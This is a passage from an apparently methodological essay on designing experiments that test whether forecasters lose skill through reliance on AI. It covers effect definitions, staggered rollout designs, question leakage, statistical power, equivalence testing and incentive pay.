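Researchers can follow far more people by measuring what they write or report about AI, but this is a less direct measure of skill. Meng and Chen searched EDGAR, the American securities regulator's database of company filings, and found that AI-related disclosures had grown more than fifty-fold. A company might mention AI because it sells AI products, wants to impress investors or has to warn them about a new risk, none of which requires its staff to rely on AI for their judgements.

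Expert.AI, a data-analysis company listed in Milan, used AI-related terms more than 40 times in its 2022 annual report, according to Bertomeu and colleagues' working paper. Its business is AI, so the count reflects its products.

Language can still be a useful measure of reliance if researchers check it against behaviour. In their published article, Bertomeu and colleagues used measures of AI-generated text on analysts' reports and found that signs of AI use fell among analysts in Italy when the ban began. This gives some confidence that the measures track actual use. Meng and Chen's word counts have no comparable check. Even a perfect measure of use would cover only the first step of the ratchet, because a heavy user may not have lost any skill.

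Surveys of users have a similar limit. Meng and Chen cite an industry survey in which about 91% of hedge funds reported using AI tools or planning to use them, so the figure includes firms that hadn't started. Margondai and colleagues describe a more informative survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 real uses of generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

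One would see this early in the ratchet, as people hand work to a system they trust, but also if sensible people checked reliable answers less often. Lee and colleagues surveyed people but did not test anyone without AI, and people are poor judges of their own dependence, as the Turkish students' overconfidence suggests.

### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Reduced effort is a natural explanation when people paid a flat fee skip fraction problems, but it is less convincing for the 19 Polish endoscopists. They had spent decades learning their skill, and a patient could develop cancer because of an adenoma they missed. They may still have searched less carefully without noticing. Field studies can also include working experts, whom researchers would struggle to recruit for months of deliberately impaired practice.

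The length of exposure matters even more for the ratchet, because slow atrophy may take years to show. Studies of older technologies cover such periods, but their results conflict. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. They also cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. Satellite navigation does nearly all the wayfinding for its user, while a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. If that difference explains the results, a forecaster who uses AI to gather precedents should keep more of her skill than one who copies its probabilities.

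Earnings forecasts would suit a longer study because analysts' records go back to well before ChatGPT. If a ban happened now, researchers could compare an analyst's accuracy before she adopted AI, while she used it, and after she suddenly lost it. The analysts in Italy had had access to ChatGPT for four months before the ban, whereas an analyst in late 2026 could have used it for almost four years. However, a ban on a single product would be a much weaker test today because analysts could switch to other chatbots. Google's rival to ChatGPT was not yet available in Europe during the Italian ban.

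## Assigning and withdrawing the aid

The Italian ban cut off every analyst in the country on the same day. An experimenter can instead randomize who gets an AI, when they get it and when they lose it, and this design determines which effects the experiment can measure. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what a trial should estimate when people use the same algorithm many times. They write mainly about doctors, but their definitions also apply to forecasters.

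### Four effects of the same AI

Suppose that forecasters answer a batch of questions in each of several rounds. In any round, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of them a difference in average accuracy between two histories of AI use. With Y for average accuracy in that round:

- Global effect: τ = Y(aided in every round so far) − Y(never aided)
- Immediate effect: δ = Y(aided now for the first time) − Y(never aided)
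- Habituation effect: Δ = Y(aided in every round so far) − Y(aided now for the first time)
- Skilling effect: λ = Y(aided in every round until now, then unaided) − Y(never aided)

(The letters δ and Δ had other meanings in the models of skill loss.) When the immediate and habituation effects are added, the term for first-time users cancels, so that

δ + Δ = τ

In a made-up example, forecasters in round 5 have an average Brier score of 0.20 if they have never had the AI, 0.18 if they are using it for the first time, and 0.16 if they have had it all along. Those who had it for four rounds and have just lost it score 0.23. Lower Brier scores are better, so the order of subtraction is reversed to make a positive effect an improvement.

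| Effect in round 5 | Brier scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.20 − 0.18 | +0.02 |
| Habituation | 0.18 − 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Global | 0.20 − 0.16 | +0.04 |
| Skilling | 0.20 − 0.23 | −0.03 |

An employer who looked only at the global effect would be pleased with this AI. The habituation effect is also positive, because experienced users copy the AI more closely and the AI is the better forecaster. An employer could not tell from either effect that these people now forecast worse alone. Only the skilling effect is relevant to the ratchet's second step.

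The immediate and habituation effects still help explain why the benefit of an AI changes over time. Suppose the gap between always-aided and never-aided forecasters grows from 0.02 in round 1 to 0.04 in round 5. If people who first get the AI in round 5 gain only 0.02, as in the table, the other 0.02 comes from habituation. If they gain the full 0.04 at once, repeated use doesn't explain the growth, and the later questions may have suited the AI better.

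When the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect negative, people may be following the algorithm too readily or may have started to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. In forecasting, researchers could largely tell by recording how much weight people give the AI, since that weight rises if they follow it too readily and falls if they start to ignore it.

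### Always, never or question by question

Most trials are not set up to detect these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial at least one person used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after removal. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the screening and the first round of data extraction, and the human reviewer who checked its work changed 36 of its entries on this question. The count also combines trials that examined repeated use with trials that examined removal, so the number that measured what happens after removal may be well below 51.

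The most common design, used in 124 of the trials, kept each person in one condition throughout, typically always aided or never aided. This is the most efficient way to estimate the global effect. It can't separate the immediate and habituation parts of that effect, because nobody starts using the aid partway through. It also can't show a skilling effect, because nobody loses the aid.

Giving everyone an unassisted test at the end, as Liu and colleagues did with fraction problems, does measure a skilling effect. But it measures the effect after only one length of exposure, and only once if the experiment ends there.

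Another 46 trials randomized the aid separately for each decision, so each person worked both with and without it. Each person serves as her own comparison, which removes much of the noise from differences in ability. This design works well if each answer depends only on whether the aid is present for that question. But if earlier exposure changes later behaviour, the aided answers come from people who are only partly used to the AI and the unaided answers come from people who have used it a good deal, so neither set matches the conditions compared in the global effect.

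A simplified example with yes-or-no questions shows the size of the problem. An algorithm is right 80% of the time. People working alone agree with it on half the questions, people seeing its answers for the first time agree on 70%, and people who have seen its answer to every question for a long time agree on 90%. If they agree as often when it is wrong as when it is right, they are correct on 50%, 62% and 74% of questions respectively, and the global effect after long use is 24 percentage points.

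Now suppose a coin toss determines whether each question comes with the algorithm. People get only half as much exposure to it, so they agree with it on about 80% of the aided questions. They get 68% of the aided questions right and still get 50% of the unaided ones right. The measured benefit is therefore 18 points, a quarter less than the true effect.

Wang and Baiocchi derive this bias for a long trial in which people follow the algorithm more and more:

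bias = −(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β

Here p is the chance that a question comes with the aid, μ is the algorithm's accuracy, and β is how much long exposure adds to the rate of agreement. With p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the bias is −0.06, the same 6 points. The bias has the opposite sign when people become less willing to follow an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, because a mixed schedule shows them fewer mistakes than constant use would. This change needs quick feedback, so it might happen slowly in forecasters who wait weeks for an outcome.

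These examples assume that the skilling effect is zero, which an experiment on the ratchet can't assume. Suppose that having the AI on half the questions produces half of each change in the Brier scores above. Aided answers then score 0.17 and unaided answers 0.215, so the estimated benefit is 0.045, while the true global effect is 0.04. The estimate is close only because two errors nearly cancel. Incomplete habituation lowers it by 0.01, and lost skill raises it by 0.015 by worsening the unaided scores. The researchers would publish a plausible estimate without learning that their participants had lost skill.

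The colonoscopy researchers warned of the same inflation in trials where doctors alternate between working with AI and without it. Wang and Baiocchi prove that question-by-question randomization is always biased if more exposure moves the accuracy of aided and unaided answers in the same direction. That condition can fail under the ratchet, since exposure may improve aided answers and harm unaided ones, so the bias could happen to be zero. Even then, the estimate would leave out the skilling effect. Estimating that effect from a mixed schedule requires assumptions about how the effects of exposure build up and fade, which is what the experiment should find out.

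### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi's alternative is to stagger both the start and the end of the aid. They build on *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019), which is about interventions whose effects wear off. In one of its examples, monthly reports to American households on their energy use cut consumption at first but had much less effect after a few more reports. Basse and colleagues separated the immediate effect from habituation. In one of their schedules, different people start treatment in different periods, so the treated periods form a wedge when shaded on a chart. Wang and Baiocchi add a second wedge of people who begin with the aid and lose it at different times.

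With five rounds, the stepped double wedge has ten groups. A dash marks a round without the AI.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aided | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in round 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in round 3 | – | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in round 4 | – | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in round 5 | – | – | – | – | AI |
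| Loses it in round 2 | AI | – | – | – | – |
| Loses it in round 3 | AI | AI | – | – | – |
| Loses it in round 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | – |
| Loses it in round 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – |
| Never aided | – | – | – | – | – |

Every effect comes from comparing groups within one column, so all the forecasters in a comparison can answer the same questions at the same time. In round 4, for instance, the skilling effect is the accuracy of the group that has just lost the AI minus the accuracy of everyone who has not yet had it, namely the never-aided group and the group that starts in round 5. The immediate effect compares the group that starts in round 4 with those same unexposed people. The habituation effect compares the round 4 starters with everyone who has had the AI from the beginning, including the group that will lose it in round 5.

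Wang and Baiocchi also calculate how many people to put in each group. Their rule minimizes the largest possible total error across the four effects. For five rounds, it puts about 15% of people in the never-aided group, 12% in the always-aided group, 42% in the four groups that start late and only 30% in the four that lose the AI. A group's first round with the AI is used to estimate two of the effects, while a group's first round without it is used to estimate only the skilling effect. Because the skilling effect matters most in an experiment on the ratchet, such an experiment should probably put fewer people in the groups that start late and more in the groups that lose the AI than this rule does.

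Splitting people into ten groups also makes each comparison noisier. Unless the experiment is large, a simpler schedule is often better for estimating the global effect alone.

#### What has to hold for the comparisons to work

The experiment requires that forecasters not react to changes in AI access before they happen. Basse and colleagues point out that people who know their future treatment may change their behaviour in advance. A forecaster who knows she will lose the AI in round 4 might start practising in round 3, and her accuracy would then seem to fall less than that of someone caught by surprise. The experimenter could tell everyone that access may change, but not when. All the groups would then be equally uncertain, though the result would apply to people who know they might lose the AI.

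One person's use of AI must also not affect other people's forecasts. Forecasters in a tournament often read each other's comments, so an AI's forecast could easily reach the never-aided group. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole clusters of people to the same schedule when that is a risk. The never-aided group must also avoid using AI outside the study, which may require supervised sessions, since many Italian programmers probably found a way around a national ban within days.

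Their paper covers discrete decisions, such as whether a patient has a disease, made with a fixed algorithm that gives one recommendation. They exclude large language models because a chatbot writes free text, responds to each user's prompts and may adapt to the user over time. The four definitions still make sense for probability forecasts, since they require only an average score, but the formula for bias does not transfer directly.

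An experimenter can meet the requirement for a fixed algorithm by generating the AI's forecast and reasoning for every question beforehand and showing all participants the same text. This makes the comparisons cleaner but removes the conversation, which may be how people learn from a chatbot or come to depend on it. If participants use a live chatbot, the experimenter should at least use the same version of the model throughout.

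### From one test to a recovery curve

Wang and Baiocchi estimate the skilling effect only in the round when a group loses the aid, and they don't use the group's results from later rounds. An experimenter could use those results to track recovery by continuing to compare the group with people who never had the aid. Their paper doesn't include this extension, and nobody is known to have tried it in forecasting.

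For a group that loses the AI in round t, the recovery curve consists of

accuracy of that group − accuracy of never-aided people

in rounds t, t + 1, t + 2 and so on. Here is how it might look for the group that loses the AI in round 3, again with invented Brier scores:

| Round | Lost the AI in round 3 | Never aided | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
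| 5 | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.01 |

Compared with the never-aided group, the group was catching up the whole time. Its own scores slipped in round 5, after a small recovery, because the questions were harder. The comparison can also prevent us from overestimating a recovery. If the never-aided group had improved to 0.18 by round 5, a group that returned to its old level of 0.20 would still be 0.02 behind.

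The comparison group shrinks as the experiment goes on, because people due to start late belong to it only until they receive the aid. By round 5, only the people assigned never to receive it are left. An experimenter who wants a recovery curve should make that group larger than Wang and Baiocchi's rule suggests.

A more serious difficulty is that the people who used the AI longest have the least time to recover. The group that loses it in round 2 has used it for one round and then works alone for four, while the group that loses it in round 5 has used it for four rounds and then works alone for only one. The ratchet hypothesis predicts the most damage after long exposure, so the experiment needs extra rounds at the end in which these groups and the never-aided group all work alone. In the earlier example of the Bayesian rule, regaining half of the lost precision takes about 34 weeks, so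 a one-month follow-up could make slow recovery look like no recovery.

Tracking a group after it loses the AI shows whether people recover from a given amount of use. Comparing groups at the same point after removal, for example one round later, shows whether longer use does more harm. Comparing all the groups in round 5 would mix the effects of length of use and recovery time, because the people who used the AI longest also lost it most recently.

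Each unassisted round gives people practice, so the curve shows how fast they recover while forecasting regularly. It doesn't show whether skill returns with time alone. Some people could take a break after losing the AI and then return for a single test. This would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of time.

Dropouts could distort the curve as well. Forecasters who find the work unpleasant without the AI may leave, and if those who leave have lost the most skill, the group will seem to recover. Uneven exclusions already spoiled the first fraction experiment. Researchers should report how many people leave each group and compare the pretest scores of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

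All this describes forecasters who have no access to the AI after removal. A later section covers whether they would choose to go back to it.

### Training people to a plateau first

Wang and Baiocchi write that a negative skilling effect suggests deskilling. The effect can also be negative if people who had the aid lost no skill but learned less than the never-aided group, which spent the same rounds practising. This would be true of the newcomer in the first section.

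If everyone takes a pretest and random assignment has given the groups equal skill at the start, then

skilling effect = aided group's change since the pretest − never-aided group's change since the pretest

where an improvement counts as positive. For the veteran in the first section this was −0.03 − 0 (skill loss), and for the newcomer it was 0.02 − 0.05 (missed learning). A mixture is possible too. If the aided group has worsened by 0.01 while the never-aided group has improved by 0.02, a third of the shortfall is skill loss and the rest is missed learning.

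A pretest alone is not enough, however, because the questions change. If never-aided forecasters score better in round 5 than on the pretest, they may have learned something or the questions may have been easier. The experimenter can largely avoid this ambiguity by training everyone before the pretest until their scores stop improving. After that, further practice should add little, and any change in the never-aided group's scores mostly reflects the questions. The skilling effect then measures how far the aided group has fallen below its own earlier level.

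To establish a plateau, the experimenter should see scores stay level over several sessions, spaced as they are in the main experiment. Passing a test once isn't enough, since all of Volz's students did that, and even those who kept using the manual device were much less accurate two weeks later.

Under the Bayesian rule, someone who trains on twenty questions a week and then drops to five will get worse even without an AI, so training and the later rounds should involve about the same workload. If the never-aided group still declines on questions of similar difficulty, its skill was not stable, and the size of the aided group's skill loss is uncertain.

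Recruiting experienced forecasters would shorten the training, but many of them already use AI, so their skills may have declined somewhat before the pretest. Training participants to a plateau also makes the results less applicable to newcomers, because it completes most of the learning that newcomers could miss. An employer worried about junior analysts would need to run the same schedule with untrained people, and should describe any shortfall as missed learning unless participants' scores fall below their pretest level.

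### A randomized rollout at work

Many people will use an AI at work for a year, which is longer than most would spend forecasting in a laboratory. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) propose a way to study workers who check for errors alongside an automated checker, such as engineers who review software changes.

They worry that a better checker can leave people less able to cope without it. In a simulated organization with a highly informative checker, the combined system catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The difference arises in the model because the organization with the better checker stops paying for routine practice.

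Gan and Gan propose giving the tool to teams in a random order until every team has it. They would measure expertise before the rollout, then record how much each team relies on the tool, how much it practises and what training it gets. From time to time they would take the tool away for a controlled test, in which people look for errors that the researchers have planted or can verify independently. They could then compare teams that received the tool early with teams still waiting for it. Since the share of teams with the tool grows over time, the analysis would have to allow for anything else that changed in the same months.

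A separate random draw would decide which teams get extra training to replace the practice they have lost. If that training prevents a decline, lost practice is a likely cause. None of the field studies in the previous section could test this.

Repeated tests would also help researchers choose between Meng and Chen's two rules for skill. Gan and Gan's equation for skill has the same form as the Bayesian rule. With several test scores and a practice record for each person, researchers could estimate both the rate of forgetting and the gain from practice. They would need many test cases, because a single test of ordinary length is too noisy to detect the skill lost in one period.

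An employer would be more likely to approve the rollout than a double wedge, since no team has to give up the tool for good. But the rollout would not produce a recovery curve, because each team goes back to the tool after the test and by the end no team without it is left for comparison. A firm that buys AI forecasts for its analysts could measure recovery by keeping a few teams unaided and having a few others give up the AI for several months. Gan and Gan report no results from such a study, and their proposal concerns finding errors, so a version for forecasters would also need its own unassisted test.

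## Choosing forecasting questions and measuring accuracy

Luck strongly affects a forecaster's score, and the loss of skill that an experiment looks for may be small. The number of questions and participants needed to tell the two apart depends largely on the kind of question.

### Four kinds of task

An experimenter could ask about future world events, or about past events with the outcome hidden. Participants could also extend a time series, such as a country's monthly inflation rate. Or they could do an artificial task in which they see a few cues and estimate the chance of an outcome whose true probability the experimenter has set.

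| Task | Realism | Delay before feedback | Risk that the answer is already known | Can people learn it during the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live world events | High | Weeks or months | None, but people can copy public forecasts | Slowly |
| Past events | Fairly high | None | High, for people and AI | Probably |
| Time series | Moderate | None for old data, weeks for live data | Low if the data are live or unlabelled | Partly |
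| Artificial cues | Low | None | None | Yes, if the rule is simple |

Live questions are closest to the analyst's job, but they take a long time to resolve. Schoenegger and colleagues collected forecasts more than five weeks before their questions resolved. With that delay and weekly rounds, participants would finish round 5 before learning how they had done in round 1.

This makes learning slow. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, includes an analysis comparing the first 50 and last 50 predictions of people who had made more than 100. Their Brier scores had not improved. This is weak evidence because the later questions may have been harder, but training novices on live questions until their accuracy stops improving could well take longer than most experiments last. Participants can also copy the crowd's forecasts if the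 questions come from a public platform.

#### Past events and leaked answers

Questions about past events allow immediate feedback, but participants may remember the outcome or look it up. The AI's training data may also include reports of the outcome. The AI would then look more accurate than any real forecaster could be, and people would probably rely on it more than they would on a real forecaster.

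Hiding the outcome from an AI is hard. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to use only what it knew by a certain date does not reliably work, because models are poor at dating their own knowledge. Web searches limited by date can also reveal the outcome. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to earlier that year. One result was listed with a January date but mentioned the prize.

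Researchers often check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data end. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that, even without leaks, scores can drop on the later events because the model's background knowledge is less current. It found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison.

The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a test in 2025 includes an old question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been scored by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues, who use this example, found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for a similar reason. Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates another problem, because news mostly covers things that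 happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. A participant who got instant feedback could learn the same shortcut, which wouldn't help with real forecasting.

An experimenter could avoid most of this by using AI forecasts saved before the events, on questions too obscure for participants to remember. Anonymous cases also work. Noti and Chen's participants predicted the behaviour of real defendants but had no names to look up.

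#### Time series and artificial tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute uses time series in its tests of skill. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* that a series always has a future value to predict, so researchers can reuse the question with a later date. Experimenters can give immediate feedback by using old data, if they remove the labels and change the scale so that participants can't recognise the series. This also prevents participants from using anything they know about the world.

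Numerical answers need a rule for extreme values. Schoenegger and colleagues had planned to trim the largest and smallest errors only in the control group, but they trimmed them in all the groups because outliers made the groups' average errors differ by up to a thousandfold on some questions. An experimenter can largely avoid this problem by asking for the probability that the series will exceed some value.

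In an artificial version of the analyst's work, participants could read about bills in an invented legislature. Each description might say whether the governor supports the bill, whether a neighbouring state has passed a similar one, and how long the session has left. The experimenter would set the probability of passage for each combination of these facts. Participants could see hundreds of cases with immediate feedback, and they could not look up the answers.

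In real forecasting, an analyst has to find precedents and decide which of them matter, but an artificial task gives her the relevant facts. It could therefore miss the loss of the skills she stopped practising. Skills learned in an hour may also fade faster than those built over years. A sensible compromise would be to use artificial cases in most rounds and add some live questions before participants get the AI and after they lose access to it, to see whether any loss carries over to real forecasting.

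### How chance hides a difference in skill

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. One forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, so the first forecaster is ahead by 0.01 on average. On a single question, she wins by 0.07 if the event happens and loses by 0.13 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.09, roughly nine times the average gap.

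Averaging over more questions reduces the noise. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, so the gap reaches twice its standard error at 336 independent questions. An experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about half the time. It would need about 660 questions to have an 80% chance of finding one.

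More generally, if one forecaster gives the true probability p and the other is off by e, the gap is twice its standard error after

16 × p × (1 − p) / e²

questions. Halving the mistake from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the number from 336 to 1,344. Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test* gives a lower figure, on the order of 100 questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. By the same formula, 100 questions are enough if the weaker forecaster is off by about 0.18. That may be reasonable for comparing a superforecaster with an ordinary one, but somebody who has lost a little skill may be off by much less.

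The questions also have to be independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who bets on one candidate to win a presidential election and adjusts all her forecasts of American politics to match. She is equally likely to do very well or very badly. Twenty questions that depend on the same election therefore provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones.

#### What adding people can and can't fix

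Recruiting more people does not necessarily help, because they all forecast the same outcome. If everyone in one group says 0.7 and everyone in the other says 0.6, the difference between the groups' scores on that question is either 0.07 or −0.13, however large the groups are.

Adding people helps much more when their errors point in different directions. Suppose everyone in the first group says 0.7, while half of the second group says 0.6 and the other half says 0.8. If the event happens, the average squared error is 0.09 for the first group and 0.10 for the second. If it doesn't, the averages are 0.49 and 0.50. The gap is 0.01 either way, so the comparison doesn't depend on the outcome. In Meng and Chen's theory, a loss of skill makes errors more variable, which researchers can detect with a large group. A bias that many people share, such as overestimating the chance of dramatic events,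 still takes many questions to detect.

### Scoring against a known probability

An artificial task can remove the noise from outcomes altogether. The expected Brier score of a forecast f has two parts:

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part, 0.21 in the example, comes from chance and is the same for everybody. The second is the forecaster's own error. If the experimenter knows p, she can score people on the second part alone. The forecaster who says 0.7 then gets 0 and the one who says 0.6 gets 0.01, whether or not the event happens, so the experimenter needs only one question instead of 336.

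A real test would still need more than one case, since people's judgements vary between cases. But it could fit in a single session, and participants could continue to see actual outcomes as feedback, so they would have to learn from noisy experience as real forecasters do.

Nobody knows the true probability of a live question, but researchers can score a forecaster against the average forecast of a large crowd, which is called proxy scoring. Telling the Future reports that proxy scores are almost as good at evaluating forecasters as scores based on outcomes, and they are available immediately. But they have a serious flaw for an experiment on the ratchet, because if members of the crowd use AI, someone who has learned to imitate an AI will get a good proxy score even when the AI is wrong.

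### How many people the experiment needs

Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To compare the averages of two equal groups, they need about

15.7 / d²

people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations of individual scores.

| Comparison | Effect | People per arm |
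|---|---|---|
| Single test | 0.45 | 78 |
| Single test | 0.20 | 392 |
| Single test | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| Change between two tests correlated at 0.7 | 0.10 | 942 |

The effects of 0.45 and 0.20 are close to those in Liu and colleagues' two experiments on fractions. Schoenegger and colleagues also chose 0.20 as the smallest effect they wanted to detect. With 492 people in their main group and 328 in the control group, they had about the same power as an experiment with 394 people in each group.

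If people recover half of a 0.20 loss, the remaining effect is 0.10. Detecting it requires four times as many participants as detecting the original loss, so an experiment just large enough to detect the loss is far too small to track the recovery.

Measuring change within people can reduce this number. Suppose everyone takes one test just after the AI is removed and another some weeks later. If the aided group's shortfall shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10, its members have improved by 0.10 more than the never-aided group. When scores on the two tests are correlated at r, the variance of people's changes is 2 × (1 − r) times the variance of a single score. With r = 0.7, this ratio is 0.6, so the study needs 1,570 × 0.6 = 942 people per arm. If r is below 0.5, changes vary more than single scores, and the study needs more people instead of fewer.

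Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects lasting differences between people. Two equally reliable tests can't correlate more strongly than their reliability, so a correlation of 0.7 requires a reliability of at least 0.7. A noisy test also makes effects look smaller. If a test has a reliability of 0.5, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations in true skill shrinks to about 0.14 in the scores, and the experiment needs 785 people per arm, twice as many as with a perfect test. Asking each person more questions makes the test more reliable and reduces the number of people needed.

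These figures are for each arm of a single comparison, so the ten groups of a stepped double wedge would need many more people in total.

### A non-significant gap is not recovery

Suppose an aided group of 392 people is 0.20 standard deviations behind the never-aided group just after losing access to the AI. A month later it is 0.08 behind, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.22 to +0.06. The difference is no longer significant, but this doesn't show that people have recovered, because the interval includes both 0 (full recovery) and −0.20 (no recovery).

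Claims about AI forecasters have the same weakness. When the Forecasting Research Institute called several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, it meant that it could not reject the hypothesis that they were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. With fewer questions, a clearly worse system could have received the same description. From the near-tie between bots and professionals, Wilson concludes only that the sample can't confirm that the professionals were ahead.

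In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the groups differ by an important amount. The researcher decides in advance the largest gap that would be unimportant, say 0.10 standard deviations, and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a larger shortfall and one to rule out a larger advantage. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.20 to +0.04, so she can't declare the groups equivalent. With 2,000 people per arm and a shortfall of 0.03, the interval would run from −0.08 to +0.02, and she could.

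Even if people have recovered completely, the test requires about 1,710 people per arm for 80% power with this margin. Adjusting for pretest scores that correlate at 0.7 with the final scores cuts that to about 870.

A wider equivalence margin would need fewer people, but the margin has to be well below the original loss. With a margin of 0.25, a group that had recovered none of a 0.20 loss could pass the equivalence test. The researcher also has to find a loss first, because equivalence a month later can't show recovery if the groups never differed.

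### Measuring skill in a short test

Forecasting skill seems stable enough to measure. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) note in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, their study of a tournament over two seasons, that forecasters with good records tend to keep them. But it is hard to measure skill before participants lose patience. Telling the Future's author spent nine months building up a record in the original Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament.

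The Forecasting Research Institute developed a one-hour test that combines real forecasting questions with cognitive tasks, such as updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The real questions still take a month or more to resolve. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on a wide range of events. People who score in the top fifth forecast about as accurately as previously identified superforecasters.

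The cognitive tasks can produce results on the same day. Merkle and colleagues gave a battery of them to 1,194 people, who also made forecasts for 36 time series. The correlation between cognitive scores and forecasting error was about −0.67, so people with higher scores tended to make smaller errors. In an earlier pilot with 170 people, the full battery took 103 minutes and had a correlation of −0.70 with error, while a 17-minute selection of tasks had a correlation of −0.61. One of the most efficient tasks measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a larger chance than 1 in 10.

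These correlations describe differences between people, but a ratchet experiment needs to detect changes within each person over time. After a year of copying an AI's forecasts, someone may stop looking for precedents and forecast much worse, but still know that 1 in 10 is more than 9 in 100. Their cognitive scores would then stay stable even though their forecasting had declined.

The cognitive tasks are better suited to the start of an experiment, when researchers could use them to make sure the groups have similar ability and to collect data for adjusting the analysis. The outcome measure should be accuracy on forecasting questions. Merkle and colleagues also found that most of the tasks provide more information about weak forecasters than strong ones, so the tasks would be a poor way to track experts.

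#### Matched question sets

Each test of skill needs new questions, since people remember old ones, and the sets have to be equally difficult. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, use a statistical model that separates the person from the question. They divide each error by the past variability of the series, so that petrol prices and inflation rates share a scale. The spread of a person's errors on a question is then

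question difficulty / exp(a × ability)

Here a is the question's discrimination, which measures how strongly it separates good forecasters from bad ones. If a is 0.5, a person whose ability is one unit higher has errors about 39% smaller. The model fits the ratchet theory well because the theory's precision, q, also describes the spread of errors.

An experimenter could use estimates from a separate group of people to build question sets that match on difficulty and discrimination. A set of questions so easy that everyone answers them well can't reveal a loss of skill. Setti and colleagues found that the properties of their questions were reasonably stable over a month, but warn that many things could change them. For example, oil prices may become much harder to forecast when a war starts.

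For past events and artificial tasks, half of each group can also take set A first and set B later, while the other half takes them in the opposite order, so any leftover difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. Live questions expire, so the experimenter has to rely on giving the aided and never-aided groups the same questions at the same time.

### Keeping the AI's accuracy constant

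If an AI improves halfway through an experiment, that alone could make people rely on it more, and this is a risk with commercial chatbots. In November, Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models like ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. A year-long experiment that always used the latest chatbot would compare people with several different AIs.

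Using one version of a model throughout is not enough to keep its accuracy steady across rounds, because accuracy also depends on the questions. Schoenegger and colleagues used a single dated version of GPT-4-Turbo, and its direct forecasts as a superforecasting assistant missed by 4% on the number of commercial flights and by 55% on the number of AI papers. If one round had more questions like the one about AI papers, the AI would seem to have got worse.

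An artificial task also lets the experimenter hold the AI's accuracy constant, by adding a random error to the true probability to construct each forecast. If the typical error is 0.05, the AI's expected Brier score is 0.0025 worse than the best possible score in every round. The experimenter could also raise or lower the AI's accuracy while keeping the questions equally hard. The written reasons that accompany the forecasts should stay similar too, because participants might learn the rule from a good explanation and forecast better alone.

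### Payment for accuracy

Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to keep trying after they lose access to the AI. But a prize for the best score encourages extreme forecasts, because someone who takes big risks is more likely to come first than someone who reports what she believes.

Schoenegger and colleagues reduced this temptation by awarding $100 each to three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate. This didn't remove it entirely, because people still had to finish in the top ten to have a chance of winning.

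Paying everyone according to the Brier score removes the temptation to misreport beliefs. For instance, each question could pay $1 minus the Brier score in dollars. Someone who believes the chance is 70% then expects 79 cents if she says so, 78 cents if she says 60%, and 75 cents if she says 50%. An honest forecast always has the highest expected payment, but careful thought earns only a few cents more than answering 50% without thinking, so the stakes per question need to be fairly high. The payment rule should also be the same for both groups and should not change when the AI is removed. Otherwise, the effect of a change in pay could be mistaken for a change in skill.

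Accuracy pay also gives people a good reason to copy the AI while they have it, as they would at work.

### Detecting secret AI use

Payment also gives people a reason to cheat. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use AI on the unassisted problems, but online participants could easily have opened a chatbot in another tab. The temptation is greater in forecasting because an ordinary chatbot may now forecast better than the participants do.

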